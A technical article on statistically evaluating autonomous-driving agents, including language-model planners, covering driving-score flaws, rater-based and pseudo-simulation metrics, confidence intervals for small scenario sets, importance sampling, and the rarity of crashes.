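- what the vehicle does while it waits for a new decision;
- which road users replay a recording, follow rules or use a learned model, and how quickly they can react;
- how the scoring treats collisions with road users who cannot react;
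- every input during the run, including cameras, object lists, maps, route points and text notices, and where each comes from;
- every tool, rule or filter between the model and the controls;
- the exact version of the model, including any changes that make it faster.

Readers can often infer whether the simulator paused while the agent computed, even when a paper omits this. If the agent takes longer to compute a decision than the simulated interval between decisions, but still acts on a fresh image every time, the simulator must have paused.

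## Scoring the runs and judging the uncertainty

After the runs, the tester has to reduce logs of every position, speed and contact to a few numbers. Each of the usual measures leaves out something that matters in rare scenes. One way to judge a measure is to ask how differently two agents could drive and still get the same score.

### Distance from a recorded path

The usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between planned and recorded positions. Suppose a human driver passed a parked van at a steady 10 m/s. One agent plans the same line at 9 m/s. It falls another metre behind every second, so its average error over six seconds is 3 metres. Another agent plans the right speed but drifts steadily towards the van, and scrapes it after six seconds, when it is 1 metre off the recorded line. Its average error is half a metre, one-sixth of the first agent's, even though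 it hits the van and the first agent does not.

### One driving score, several kinds of driver

CARLA's driving score averages over $M$ routes:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M} C_r \prod_{k} p_k^{\,n_{rk}}$$

Here $C_r$ is the percentage of route $r$ completed, $p_k$ is the penalty factor for infractions of type $k$, and $n_{rk}$ is the number of those infractions on route $r$.

Suppose hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5. An agent that drives perfectly to the middle of every route and then stops scores 50. An agent that finishes every route but hits one pedestrian on each also scores 50, as does an agent that drives half the routes perfectly and never leaves the start on the others. A developer would need to fix quite different problems in these three agents, and only the second hits pedestrians.

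The formula can even reward giving up. Imagine an agent that commits infractions at random, on average $\lambda$ per full route, each with factor $p$. If it stops after a share $x$ of the route, its expected score is

$$100\,x\,e^{-\lambda(1-p)x}$$

With $\lambda=4$ and $p=0.5$, an agent scores 13.5 for finishing the route and 18.4 for stopping halfway. A developer who tunes an agent on the driving score alone may therefore make it more likely to stop early without making its driving any safer per kilometre.

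A high average can also hide serious failures. SteerVLA averaged 95 points over ten routes with jaywalking pedestrians, which could mean nine perfect routes and one on which the car hit someone. A report should give route completion and the number of infractions of each type next to the score.

### Event rates and the distance between events

A collision rate or off-road rate is the share of runs in which the event happens at least once, so 3 collisions in 75 runs make 4%. It takes no account of how far the agent drove. The distance between events does:

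$$D = \frac{\text{total distance driven}}{\text{number of events}}$$

If two agents each have 5 events in 75 runs, both have an event rate of 6.7% per run. But if one drove 10 kilometres in total and the other, slower agent drove only 5, the first averaged 2 kilometres between events and the second averaged 1. Neither measure gives the rate of events on ordinary roads, because the tester chose the scenes.

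### Ratings by people

Human raters can give credit for a safe plan that differs from the recording. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 4,021 twenty-second clips from Waymo's driving logs, some with ratings of possible paths.

Waymo reports that the scenes in its dataset occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. The figure comes from 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. Automatic searches for events such as cut-ins, debris and emergency vehicles kept 6,888 of those miles, or 0.11%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of that. The 0.03% is therefore a share of distance driven, with all categories of scene combined. If the cars average 30 km/h, a 20-second clip covers 167 metres, and Waymo's fleet would record one about every 500 kilometres. A busy taxi would meet such a scene every few days. Particular events in the dataset may be far rarer, but the 0.03% figure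 isn't evidence of that.

To compare their clips with other datasets, Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100. They also told it to consider complexity and risk, so the score mixes rarity with danger.

For each rated clip, people chose the moment when the car had to make an important decision. A motion model generated up to 64 possible paths from that moment, software cut these to about a dozen, and raters picked three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or poor progress. Raters could deduct more for several faults at once.

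The rater feedback score then compares the agent's path with the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around each rated path $j$ is a rectangle that extends $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ to either side and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ forwards and backwards. An agent inside the rectangle gets the full rating $s_j$. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the rectangle's size:

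$$s(t)=\max_j\; s_j\times 0.1^{\max(m_j(t)-1,\,0)},\qquad m_j=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

$$\text{RFS}=\max\!\left(4,\ \frac{s(3)+s(5)}{2}\right)$$

At 11 m/s and above, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. At very low speeds they are half as large. Suppose the nearest rated path has 8 points, and the agent is within the limits after 3 seconds but 2.7 metres to one side of it after 5 seconds, which is 1.5 times the limit. The agent scores 8 at 3 seconds and $8\times0.1^{0.5}=2.5$ at 5 seconds, for an average of 5.3.

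The minimum score of 4 makes bad failures look mild. An agent that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, and so does one that exactly follows a path that the raters gave 0. A model that matches a perfect path in two thirds of the scenes and fails badly enough to get 4 in the rest averages 8.0. Poutine, a language-model system, scored 7.99, the highest of any model on the dataset's leaderboard that has a published report.

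The rectangles are also lenient in close calls. A plan that stops 7 metres beyond a stopping point with a perfect rating can still be inside the five-second limit, even if the pedestrian is within those 7 metres. The instructions also called for raters to choose a frame in which the recorded car had already begun to react. The agent receives that car's recent motion as input, so it may continue braking without having recognised why the car began to brake.

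The leaderboard is only mixed evidence for language models. Poutine scored 7.99, ahead of UniPlan, a planner without a language model, at 7.78. But UniPlan beat two other language-model systems, HMVLM (7.74) and AutoVLA (7.56), and a small network without a language model scored 7.54. Poutine's training used the rater feedback score as the reward, while AutoVLA's used displacement error, so part of Poutine's lead may come from training on the measure used for the leaderboard.

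Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the rater feedback score and displacement error, which they take as a reason to use ratings. This result shows that the two measures differ, but it doesn't show which one better predicts how well an agent drives, because both are open-loop.

### What open-loop scores predict

*Alpamayo-R1* cites a 2023 study by Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and Chitta for the point that strong open-loop results don't necessarily lead to reliable closed-loop driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study, among other studies, as evidence that displacement errors tend to favour trivial planners and those that rely on the car's past motion.

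Most driving is smooth, so a planner that only continues the last few seconds of motion stays close to the recording nearly all the time and scores well. In closed loop, the same planner hits the first stopped car in its path because it does not respond to what is ahead.

Cao and colleagues measured how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones. They ran 83 planners through nuPlan's closed-loop simulator and compared the results with those from several tests that take less compute. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

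A test that simulates the consequences of a single plan predicted closed-loop scores much better, accounting for about 70% of their variance ($R^2=0.7$). It takes the agent's plan for the next few seconds, moves the car along it among simulated drivers who can react, and scores collisions, progress and comfort. The test still counts as open-loop here because the agent never gets to revise the plan.

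Pseudo-simulation, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, adds a test of recovery. Before any agent runs, they render images from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and from positions further ahead and behind. The agent makes a new plan from each. A plan's score $s_2^i$ counts for more if its starting point is close to where the agent's own first plan would have taken it:

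$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat w_i\, s_2^i$$

Suppose an agent's first plan scores 0.9. The agent scores 1.0 from one nearby position, which has a weight of 0.7, and 0.2 from another, which has a weight of 0.3, because it fails to steer back. The weighted average for the two nearby positions is 0.76, so the combined score is $0.9\times0.76\approx0.68$. This method raised $R^2$ to 0.8.

Most of the improvement over displacement error therefore came from scoring what a plan would lead to instead of its distance from a recording. That is useful for anyone who can't run a closed-loop test. But an $R^2$ of 0.8 still allows sizeable errors. If closed-loop scores vary between planners with a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions from pseudo-simulation will typically be off by 9 points, compared with 11 for the single-plan test. Pseudo-simulation could easily misrank two good planners that differ by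 5 points.

The figure may also be somewhat optimistic for language-model agents. The 83 planners included crude ones that hold a constant speed, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve. All the planners received exact object positions and maps, so the comparison did not test whether agents respond properly to the rendered images. Cao and colleagues also chose how to combine the scores partly based on these same correlations.

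The most important limitation is that the reference was another simulator, nuPlan. If nuPlan's simulated drivers brake for an agent that pushes into small gaps, a test that needs less compute but matches nuPlan's scores will also give that behaviour high scores. Even a correlation of 1.0 would show only that the test can replace nuPlan.

### Alpamayo-R1 on 75 scenarios

The abstract of NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 12% open-loop gain on difficult scenes. It also reports that, in closed loop, reasoning cut off-road events by 35% and close encounters by 25%.

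The 12% gain is over six seconds. Over the first three seconds, the error fell by 8%, from 0.315 to 0.290 metres. An agent that replans ten times a second drives only the beginning of each path, so the later seconds matter mainly as an indication of its longer plan. The models received the route in the open-loop test on difficult scenes but not in the closed-loop test.

Even within this paper, the size of an open-loop gain was a poor predictor of the closed-loop gain. In a separate experiment, NVIDIA's team compared two ways of turning the model's output into a path. The better one reduced open-loop error by only 5% but more than doubled the distance between at-fault events, from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34 kilometres.

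For the closed-loop test of reasoning, the team ran both models in AlpaSim on 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, with replayed traffic. A run ended at the first close encounter or departure from the road. The table converts the published percentages into the nearest whole number of scenarios and adds 95% confidence intervals, which the paper does not give:

| Measure | Paths only | With reasoning |
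|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios of 75 | 13 | 8 |
| 95% interval | 10% to 27% | 5% to 20% |
| Close-encounter rate | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Scenarios of 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 95% interval | 1% to 11% | 1% to 9% |
| Distance between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| Distance between at-fault events | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

The 25% reduction in close encounters amounts to about one scenario.

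The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one when the rate is close to zero. For $k$ failures in $n$ independent runs, with $\hat p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, it gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

These intervals describe what the models might do on other scenarios of the same kind. The paper's evaluation section doesn't define its own ±. It can't be a 95% interval of this sort, which would be about ±9 percentage points for the 17%, and it doesn't match the standard error from having only 75 scenarios, which would be 4.3 points for the 17% and 3.6 for the 11%. It is most likely the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same 75 scenarios, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

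The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± values mean. If they are standard deviations across runs, and the team ran each model three times, the 6-point difference in the off-road rate would have a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2/3+2^2/3}=2.1$ points, so reasoning very probably reduced off-road events on these 75 scenarios. If each ± is already the standard error of an average, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

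Whether the gain would carry over to other difficult scenarios is less certain. Because both models drove the same scenes, a tester can leave out those in which both passed or both failed and count the rest. In the most favourable case for the reasoning model, its 8 off-road scenarios are all among the 13 of the other model. That leaves five scenes that only the reasoning model passed and none the other way round. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split this lopsided in one direction or the other with probability

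$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = 6\%$$

If the split was eight scenes to three, which also fits the totals, the probability is 23%. A list of results by scenario would show which split is right, and publishing it would take the developers almost no effort.

The at-fault distance hardly changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. But the margins are so wide that, if each ± is a standard error, the data are also compatible with a 40% difference in either direction, so the similar distances aren't evidence that the models are equally safe.

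The published figures also don't quite agree. The at-fault score leaves out close encounters in which another vehicle hits the tested one from behind. Leaving them out raised the path-only model's distance between events from 0.38 to 0.86 kilometres, so they should have made up more than half of all events. Yet close encounters account for only 4 of the 21 percentage points. Perhaps the 4% already excludes rear-end encounters. In that case, at-fault events per scenario fell by a third while the distance between them stayed the same, which would mean that the reasoning model drove about a third less far. It might have left the road less often partly because it drove more slowly. Checking this would require the total distance driven.

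### Events that the score leaves out

NVIDIA's team excluded every event in which the vehicle was more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because AlpaSim's images get worse away from that path. An agent shouldn't lose points for steering around a smear that the renderer produced.

But vehicles that are badly out of control also end up more than 4 metres away. Suppose the recorded car used the left lane of a three-lane road. An agent that crosses both other lanes and leaves the road on the right has moved at least 7 metres sideways, so its departure doesn't count. The same loss of control does count on a narrow road, where the edge is only a metre or two away. The rule can also exclude a collision that follows a long swerve around an obstacle, which is a typical failure in a rare scene.

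Excluding events can also bias a comparison, because the agent that strays further from the road has more of its failures removed. Counting the excluded events shows how much they could change the result. If a model has 8 off-road events within the limit and 5 beyond it, its off-road rate on 75 scenarios is 11% if all five were rendering faults and 17% if all five were real. A reviewer can then narrow that range by watching the five recordings.

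Stopping each run at the first event has a similar effect. An agent that leaves the road after three seconds never meets the pedestrian who would have stepped out after twelve, so a high off-road rate can lower the rate of close encounters.

*Alpamayo 1* (2025), NVIDIA's release page for the ten-billion-parameter version of the model, reports 0.73 ± 0.01 kilometres between events in a larger test of 910 scenarios. This test used twelve times as many scenarios as the earlier one, which should cut the margin of error by a factor of about 3.5. The page gives no result for a path-only model, and the scenarios and cameras differ from those of the earlier test, so we can't tell from this figure whether reasoning helped.

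NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the early figures of 12%, 35% and 25% without their margins of error. The entry still contains a note to update the number once there is a ten-billion-parameter model, and a reminder not to publish.

### When nothing fails

Suppose an agent gets through all 75 scenarios without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{75}$. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

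$$p = 1-0.05^{1/75} = 3.9\%$$

The upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, or 4% for 75 scenarios. An agent that passes all 75 could therefore still fail in one out of 25 similar scenarios. To get the limit below 1%, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure.

The runs must be independent, and in practice they often aren't. If the 75 runs are 15 scenarios with five repetitions each, an agent that can handle a scenario once will usually handle it again. The effective number of runs is roughly

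$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of repetitions and $\rho$ the correlation between them. With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.8$, 75 runs are worth about 18, and the limit rises to 15%. Small variations on one scene, such as a different colour of car, cause the same problem.

### Variation from run to run

An agent can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Part of the variation comes from the language model, which usually picks each word at random according to its probability. Picking "wait" rather than "nudge" early on can change the manoeuvre. Alpamayo-R1's path decoder adds more randomness because it starts from noise.

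The simulator can vary too. Lambertenghi and colleagues call a simulator non-deterministic, or flaky, when repeated runs of the same test end differently. A tester can fix the model's random seed and repeat the run to measure how much variation comes from the simulator, then vary the seed to see how much the model adds.

Switching off the model's randomness makes results repeatable, but it tests only one of the things the agent might do. When the model produces several outputs, the result also depends on which one is scored. NVIDIA's team scored the most likely of six outputs, instead of the best one, in its reinforcement learning experiments. That is a stricter test, but a vehicle that acts on one output drawn at random might still do worse.

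Repeating runs reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose an agent always passes 60 of 100 scenarios, always fails 20, and passes each of the other 20 half the time. Its pass rate will be about 70%, and will vary between complete repetitions of the test with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. As an estimate of the pass rate on new scenarios of the same kind, the result of one repetition has a standard error of 4.6 points. More repetitions can reduce this only to 4.0, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 100 scenarios. If each run takes the same resources, testers should therefore add scenarios before repetitions to improve this estimate.

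Repeating runs is the right choice when the question concerns a fixed set of scenes. The AlpaSim competition of autumn 2026 ranks driving systems on a private set of scenes. According to NVIDIA's official competition page, *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the leading teams will get one or two extra runs to reduce the variance of the final results. New runs also correct for luck, since the team that leads after one run is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

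### Choosing a subset after seeing the scores

SteerVLA led SimLingo by 4.77 points on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and by 8.04 points on the 80 routes that Gao and colleagues classed as long-tail, so its lead on the other 140 must have been 2.9 points. Their classification is reasonable, since roadworks and accidents are the sort of scene people mean by "long-tail". But it also includes sudden hard braking, which happens daily in heavy traffic, so another researcher could have classified the routes differently and got a different number.

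Choosing which scenario types to report after seeing the scores can create a lead where none exists. For example, two equally good agents might be tested on 40 types of scenario, with so few routes per type that the difference between their scores on each type varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher then picks the 11 types most favourable to one agent, that agent will lead by about 12 points on the subset. A weaker version of this happens without cheating when a researcher sees the scores first and then finds the scenes with large gains more interesting.

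SteerVLA's headline scores come without a margin of error, but a rough one is easy to calculate. If five in six routes score 100 and the rest score 40, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is 22. The difference between two such agents then has a margin of error of about ±4 points over 220 routes and about ±7 over 80. Both of SteerVLA's leads are slightly larger than these margins. The long-tail result would be more trustworthy if the developers had published the list of scenario types before running the test, or if someone else had drawn it up.

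### Checking the scorer

The scoring software may be wrong. In October 2026, the organisers of the AlpaSim competition fixed a bug that had been reporting false failures, rescored all the official entries and updated the rankings. In an earlier version of the competition, some scenes produced violations even when the car followed the recorded path, and one of the two tracks had no off-road scoring.

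A tester can find many of these faults by scoring the recorded human drive. Any failure the scorer reports is either a mistake by the human driver or a fault in the scoring. Cao and colleagues build this check into their measure by ignoring any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This removes false alarms caused by bad labels and allows sensible exceptions, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked truck, but it also excuses an agent that repeats a human driver's real mistake. The scorer also needs to be tested on a path that runs over the kerb or through a pedestrian, because a scorer that never reports a failure would pass the first check.

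## From test failures to a failure rate on the road

Before extra training, Alpamayo-R1 collided in 58.8% of the long-tail events that Liu and colleagues ran in AlpaSim, and Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 61.1%. Risk on the road also depends on how often a vehicle meets such events, which these percentages don't measure because a benchmark contains whatever mix its developers chose. The mix can also change which model looks safer. In scenes with cyclists, Alpamayo-R1 collided 50% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5 collided every time. In scenes with uncommon vehicles, the figures were 50% and 33.3%. There were probably only two scenes with cyclists, but if these percentages held up in a larger test, Alpamayo 1.5 could be the safer choice in a town with many uncommon vehicles and very few cyclists.

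### Exposure times failure probability

To estimate a failure rate on the road, a tester multiplies the exposure of each scenario type by the agent's probability of failing in it, then adds up the results:

$$\lambda=\sum_i e_i\,p_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the number of times type $i$ occurs per million kilometres and $p_i$ is the probability that the agent fails when it does. To count harm instead of failures, the tester also multiplies each term by $s_i$, the average harm that a failure of that type causes:

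$$R=\sum_i e_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

In the following invented example, type A occurs once per million kilometres and type B occurs 100 times:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in type A | 10% | 30% |
| Failures in type B | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average with equal weights | 5.25% | 15.05% |
| Failures per million km | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Failures per million km if A occurs five times | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Y fails a third less often than X on the road, even though the equally weighted average makes X look almost three times as safe. Type B is so common that Y's advantage of 0.4 percentage points there outweighs X's advantage of 20 points in type A. But the two agents would fail equally often if A actually occurred twice per million kilometres, and X would fail less often if it occurred five times.

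Severity can also reverse the order of X and Y. If a failure in type A does three times as much harm as one in type B, X's total is 0.8 and Y's is 1.0, even when A occurs only once.

The ranking therefore depends on an exposure rate that is hard to measure. Suppose a fleet has met type A once in a million kilometres. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.03 to 5.6 occurrences per million kilometres, so either agent could be safer. Ten occurrences in 10 million kilometres narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 1.8, which is just enough to show that Y is safer if the other numbers are right.

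The failure probabilities are also uncertain, mostly because of type B, the common scenario. With 75 runs of each type for each agent, type A, which a long-tail benchmark focuses on, adds a standard error of 0.06 failures per million kilometres to the difference between X and Y, while type B adds 0.89. The true difference is only 0.2, and reducing the 95% margin of error to that size would take about 5,700 type B runs per agent.

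The variations within a type also need to occur in realistic proportions. A tester who stages type B with pedestrians who move twice as fast as real ones, as SemanticPlan's pedestrians did on average, will probably overestimate $p_B$. Exposure also depends partly on the agent. An agent that leaves long gaps on the motorway will have more cars cut in ahead of it than the human drivers whose logs supplied $e_i$.

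*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a model with a similar structure, in which hazards appear at junctions and the driving policy sometimes fails to deal with them. When the policy's failure rate in hazardous states rose from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, the probability of a minor accident within 9,100 hours rose from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

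Testing in ordinary driving avoids the need to list scenarios or count exposures, because the vehicle meets each situation as often as it naturally occurs. However, this requires driving a long distance. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of autonomous vehicles would need to drive.

Their benchmark was the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure calculation for benchmarks, with miles in place of runs, gives the distance $n$ needed for 95% confidence:

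$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

This is about 440 million kilometres. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand vehicles would take about six and a half weeks, but the developer would have to put 10,000 unproven vehicles on public roads to find out whether they were safe.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, since one death ruins the demonstration. A vehicle twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one, and a vehicle ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out the miles needed when failures do occur:

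| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

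A test fleet can thus learn something about crashes in months or years, but not about deaths.

The human benchmark isn't fixed either. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, so the driving distances they calculate are, if anything, too short.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because the fleet would have about 100 fatalities over that distance. It does matter for large improvements in safety. For a vehicle that is 90% safer than human drivers, the formula behind the table's last row gives only 70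 million miles. But a vehicle no safer than a human driver has a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so doing so would be very weak evidence that a vehicle is safer.

Testing in simulated traffic with natural proportions is safer than testing on the road, but just as inefficient. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes simulations of four junction scenarios in HighwayEnv that took three weeks on a computer cluster. One scenario produced 1,028 failures in 707 million simulations, even though the experimenters had added sensor noise to make failures more common.

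### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by staging hazardous cases more often than they really occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure for driving tests in four steps. The numbers here are invented:

1. Start with the real probability $P(x)$ of each case and choose a harsher test probability $q(x)$. If a pedestrian steps out in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, the tester might make this happen in half of the runs.
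2. Draw the test cases from $q$. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 will contain a pedestrian who steps out.
3. Run the agent and record the failures. Suppose it hits 50 of these pedestrians and has no other collisions.
4. Multiply each failure by the ratio of its real to its test probability, and divide the total by the number of runs.

As a formula, with $I(x_i)=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q$$

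Each collision has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimate is $50\times0.0002/1000$, or one collision per 100,000 encounters. Sampling cases at their real frequency would take about 5 million runs to produce 50 collisions.

The other 500 runs, in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement, are the weak point because each has a weight of $0.9999/0.5$, or almost 2. If the agent swerves into a parked car in one of them because of a reflection, that failure adds 0.002 to the estimate, 200 times as much as the 50 pedestrian collisions combined.

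If the agent does this once in 100,000 ordinary encounters, its true failure rate is twice the first estimate. About 199 out of 200 such tests would contain no swerve and give an estimate of half the true rate, while the remaining one would give an estimate about 100 times too high. The method is correct on average across many tests, but that doesn't much help someone who can run only one.

To avoid this, the test distribution has to favour the cases in which this particular agent fails. Testers have some idea of where human drivers and conventional planners fail, but they know much less about language-model agents. If a tester stages many aggressive cut-ins and few trucks loaded with traffic cones, a failure behind a cone truck will usually be missing from the results, and will have a very large weight when it does appear.

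Large weights also arise when the tester changes many decisions slightly, because the weights of successive decisions in a run multiply. They do so in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), which applies importance sampling to a learned policy for a Go2 robot. Suppose a simulated driver would normally choose between two manoeuvres with equal probability, and the tester changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%. Each choice then has a weight of 0.83 or 1.25. If the choices have no effect on whether the agent fails, the variance of the estimate after 100 choices is 59 times as large as without the change. After 200, it is about 3,500 times as large.

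### Training traffic to cause informative crashes

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues limited this growth by changing as few decisions as possible. In their motorway simulation, most vehicles behave naturally most of the time, and only a selected vehicle makes an adversarial move at a critical moment, so only those moves need weights. They justify this by pointing out that about 91.5% of US traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles.

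To obtain the natural probabilities, they extracted 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes from recordings of drivers in Michigan and counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres in a given situation. The recordings cover motorway driving in daylight on dry roads, so the resulting crash rate applies only to those conditions.

For the next version, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to choose the adversarial moves, rewarding it for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even at the easier task of causing crashes, because almost none of the training data was relevant to a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore removed the time steps at which a crash was impossible within a short time, such as the next second, and joined up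 the rest. The resulting "dense" training data left out 99.3% of the time steps in the crash-causing task.

They then estimated how often a simulated autonomous vehicle crashed while driving 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. In natural traffic, the crash rate was 1.58 per 10 million runs. Estimating it with a 30% margin of error at 90% confidence took 190 million runs in natural traffic, but an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

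Even here, the uneven weights made each crash less informative. In the trained traffic, 3.2 runs in 1,000 ended in a crash, so 91,000 runs contain about 290 crashes. The natural simulation needed only about 30 crashes for the same precision, so each crash in the trained traffic counted for about a tenth as much as a natural one. However, crashes were 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic.

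Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system without a language model, and responded to simulated vehicles as if they were on the track. The researchers needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million runs in natural traffic.

The study calls its estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the result from its simulation of natural traffic. If the simulated drivers differ from real ones, the estimates have the same error as that simulation. It also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it includes no scenes that are difficult because of how something looks.

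This problem remains even when the simulated rate has a narrow margin of error. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which 17 of 500 road scenarios are near misses, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator passes if its rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate. In 50,000 simulated runs, the rate is 2.83%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. But because a difference of 2 points is allowed, the road rate could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.8%. The paper adds that its method needs a different statistical treatment when failures are rare.

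### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that both training and testing are so hard because dangerous events are very rare and can arise from an enormous number of combinations of weather, roads and behaviour. Most data therefore contain almost no information about these events. Liu and Feng consider "long tail" a misleading description because the shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

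Their mathematical result concerns training. A neural network learns from an average over many examples, and this average is noisier when only a few examples are relevant. If $B$ is the set of safety-critical cases, using all the data gives a variance at least

$$10^r=\frac{1}{P(B)},\qquad r=-\log_{10}P(B)$$

times as large as using only the critical cases. For events with a probability of one in a million, $r=6$ and the factor is a million. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but their measure of rarity is a logarithm. In plain terms, an event that is ten times rarer makes the variance ten times larger. The result assumes that the uncritical data cancel out on average and that critical cases do not have unusually large effects on the network. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training.

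Testing has a simpler form of the same problem. If an agent fails ten times less often, it takes ten times as many ordinary runs to estimate its failure rate equally precisely.

Liu and Feng propose three remedies: more data on rare events, better generalisation and reasoning, and fewer dangerous situations. They see language models and VLMs as promising candidates for the second. Even if language models help with training, a tester would still need to see enough rare events to confirm that the agent handles them.

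Later work has mostly tried to learn more from events other than crashes, or to make simulated traffic more realistic. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that estimates from crashes alone are too sensitive to chance and that researchers should also learn from near misses and simulations of what might have happened.

The simulated traffic matters because ordinary driving data contain few crashes, so a traffic model can match recorded speeds and gaps and still get the crash rate wrong. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where one car circulates and another is about to enter. If the simulated distances between them differ from the real ones, the simulation can underestimate how often such cars collide.

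*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses this by adding human errors to the simulated drivers. It adjusts the probability of each error until the simulated mix of crash types matches crash statistics. The adjustment assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to its probability. This is true only for small changes, so the procedure repeats the calculation several times. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide simulated road users towards more realistic dangerous behaviour.

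These corrections improve $P(x)$ for collisions between ordinary road users, but not for cases where an agent brakes hard because it has mistaken cargo for roadworks. Human drivers rarely make that error, so it barely appears in crash statistics.

### Generated scenes without a known frequency

Importance sampling can't be used when nobody knows the real probability of a scene, $P(x)$. Feng and colleagues could count lane changes in Michigan, but there is no comparable count for SemanticPlan's square dancers or the elephant in Waymo's generated videos. Without $P(x)$, the tester can't calculate a weight, so the agent's failures in such scenes can't be included in a failure rate.

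A generative model's probability for a scene depends on the prompt and the training data, so it can't substitute for the scene's frequency on the road. An elephant on a road, for example, is presumably far more common in online videos than in traffic. A tester could ask a language model to estimate the frequency directly, but if the estimate is ten times too high, the scene's contribution to the failure rate will be too.

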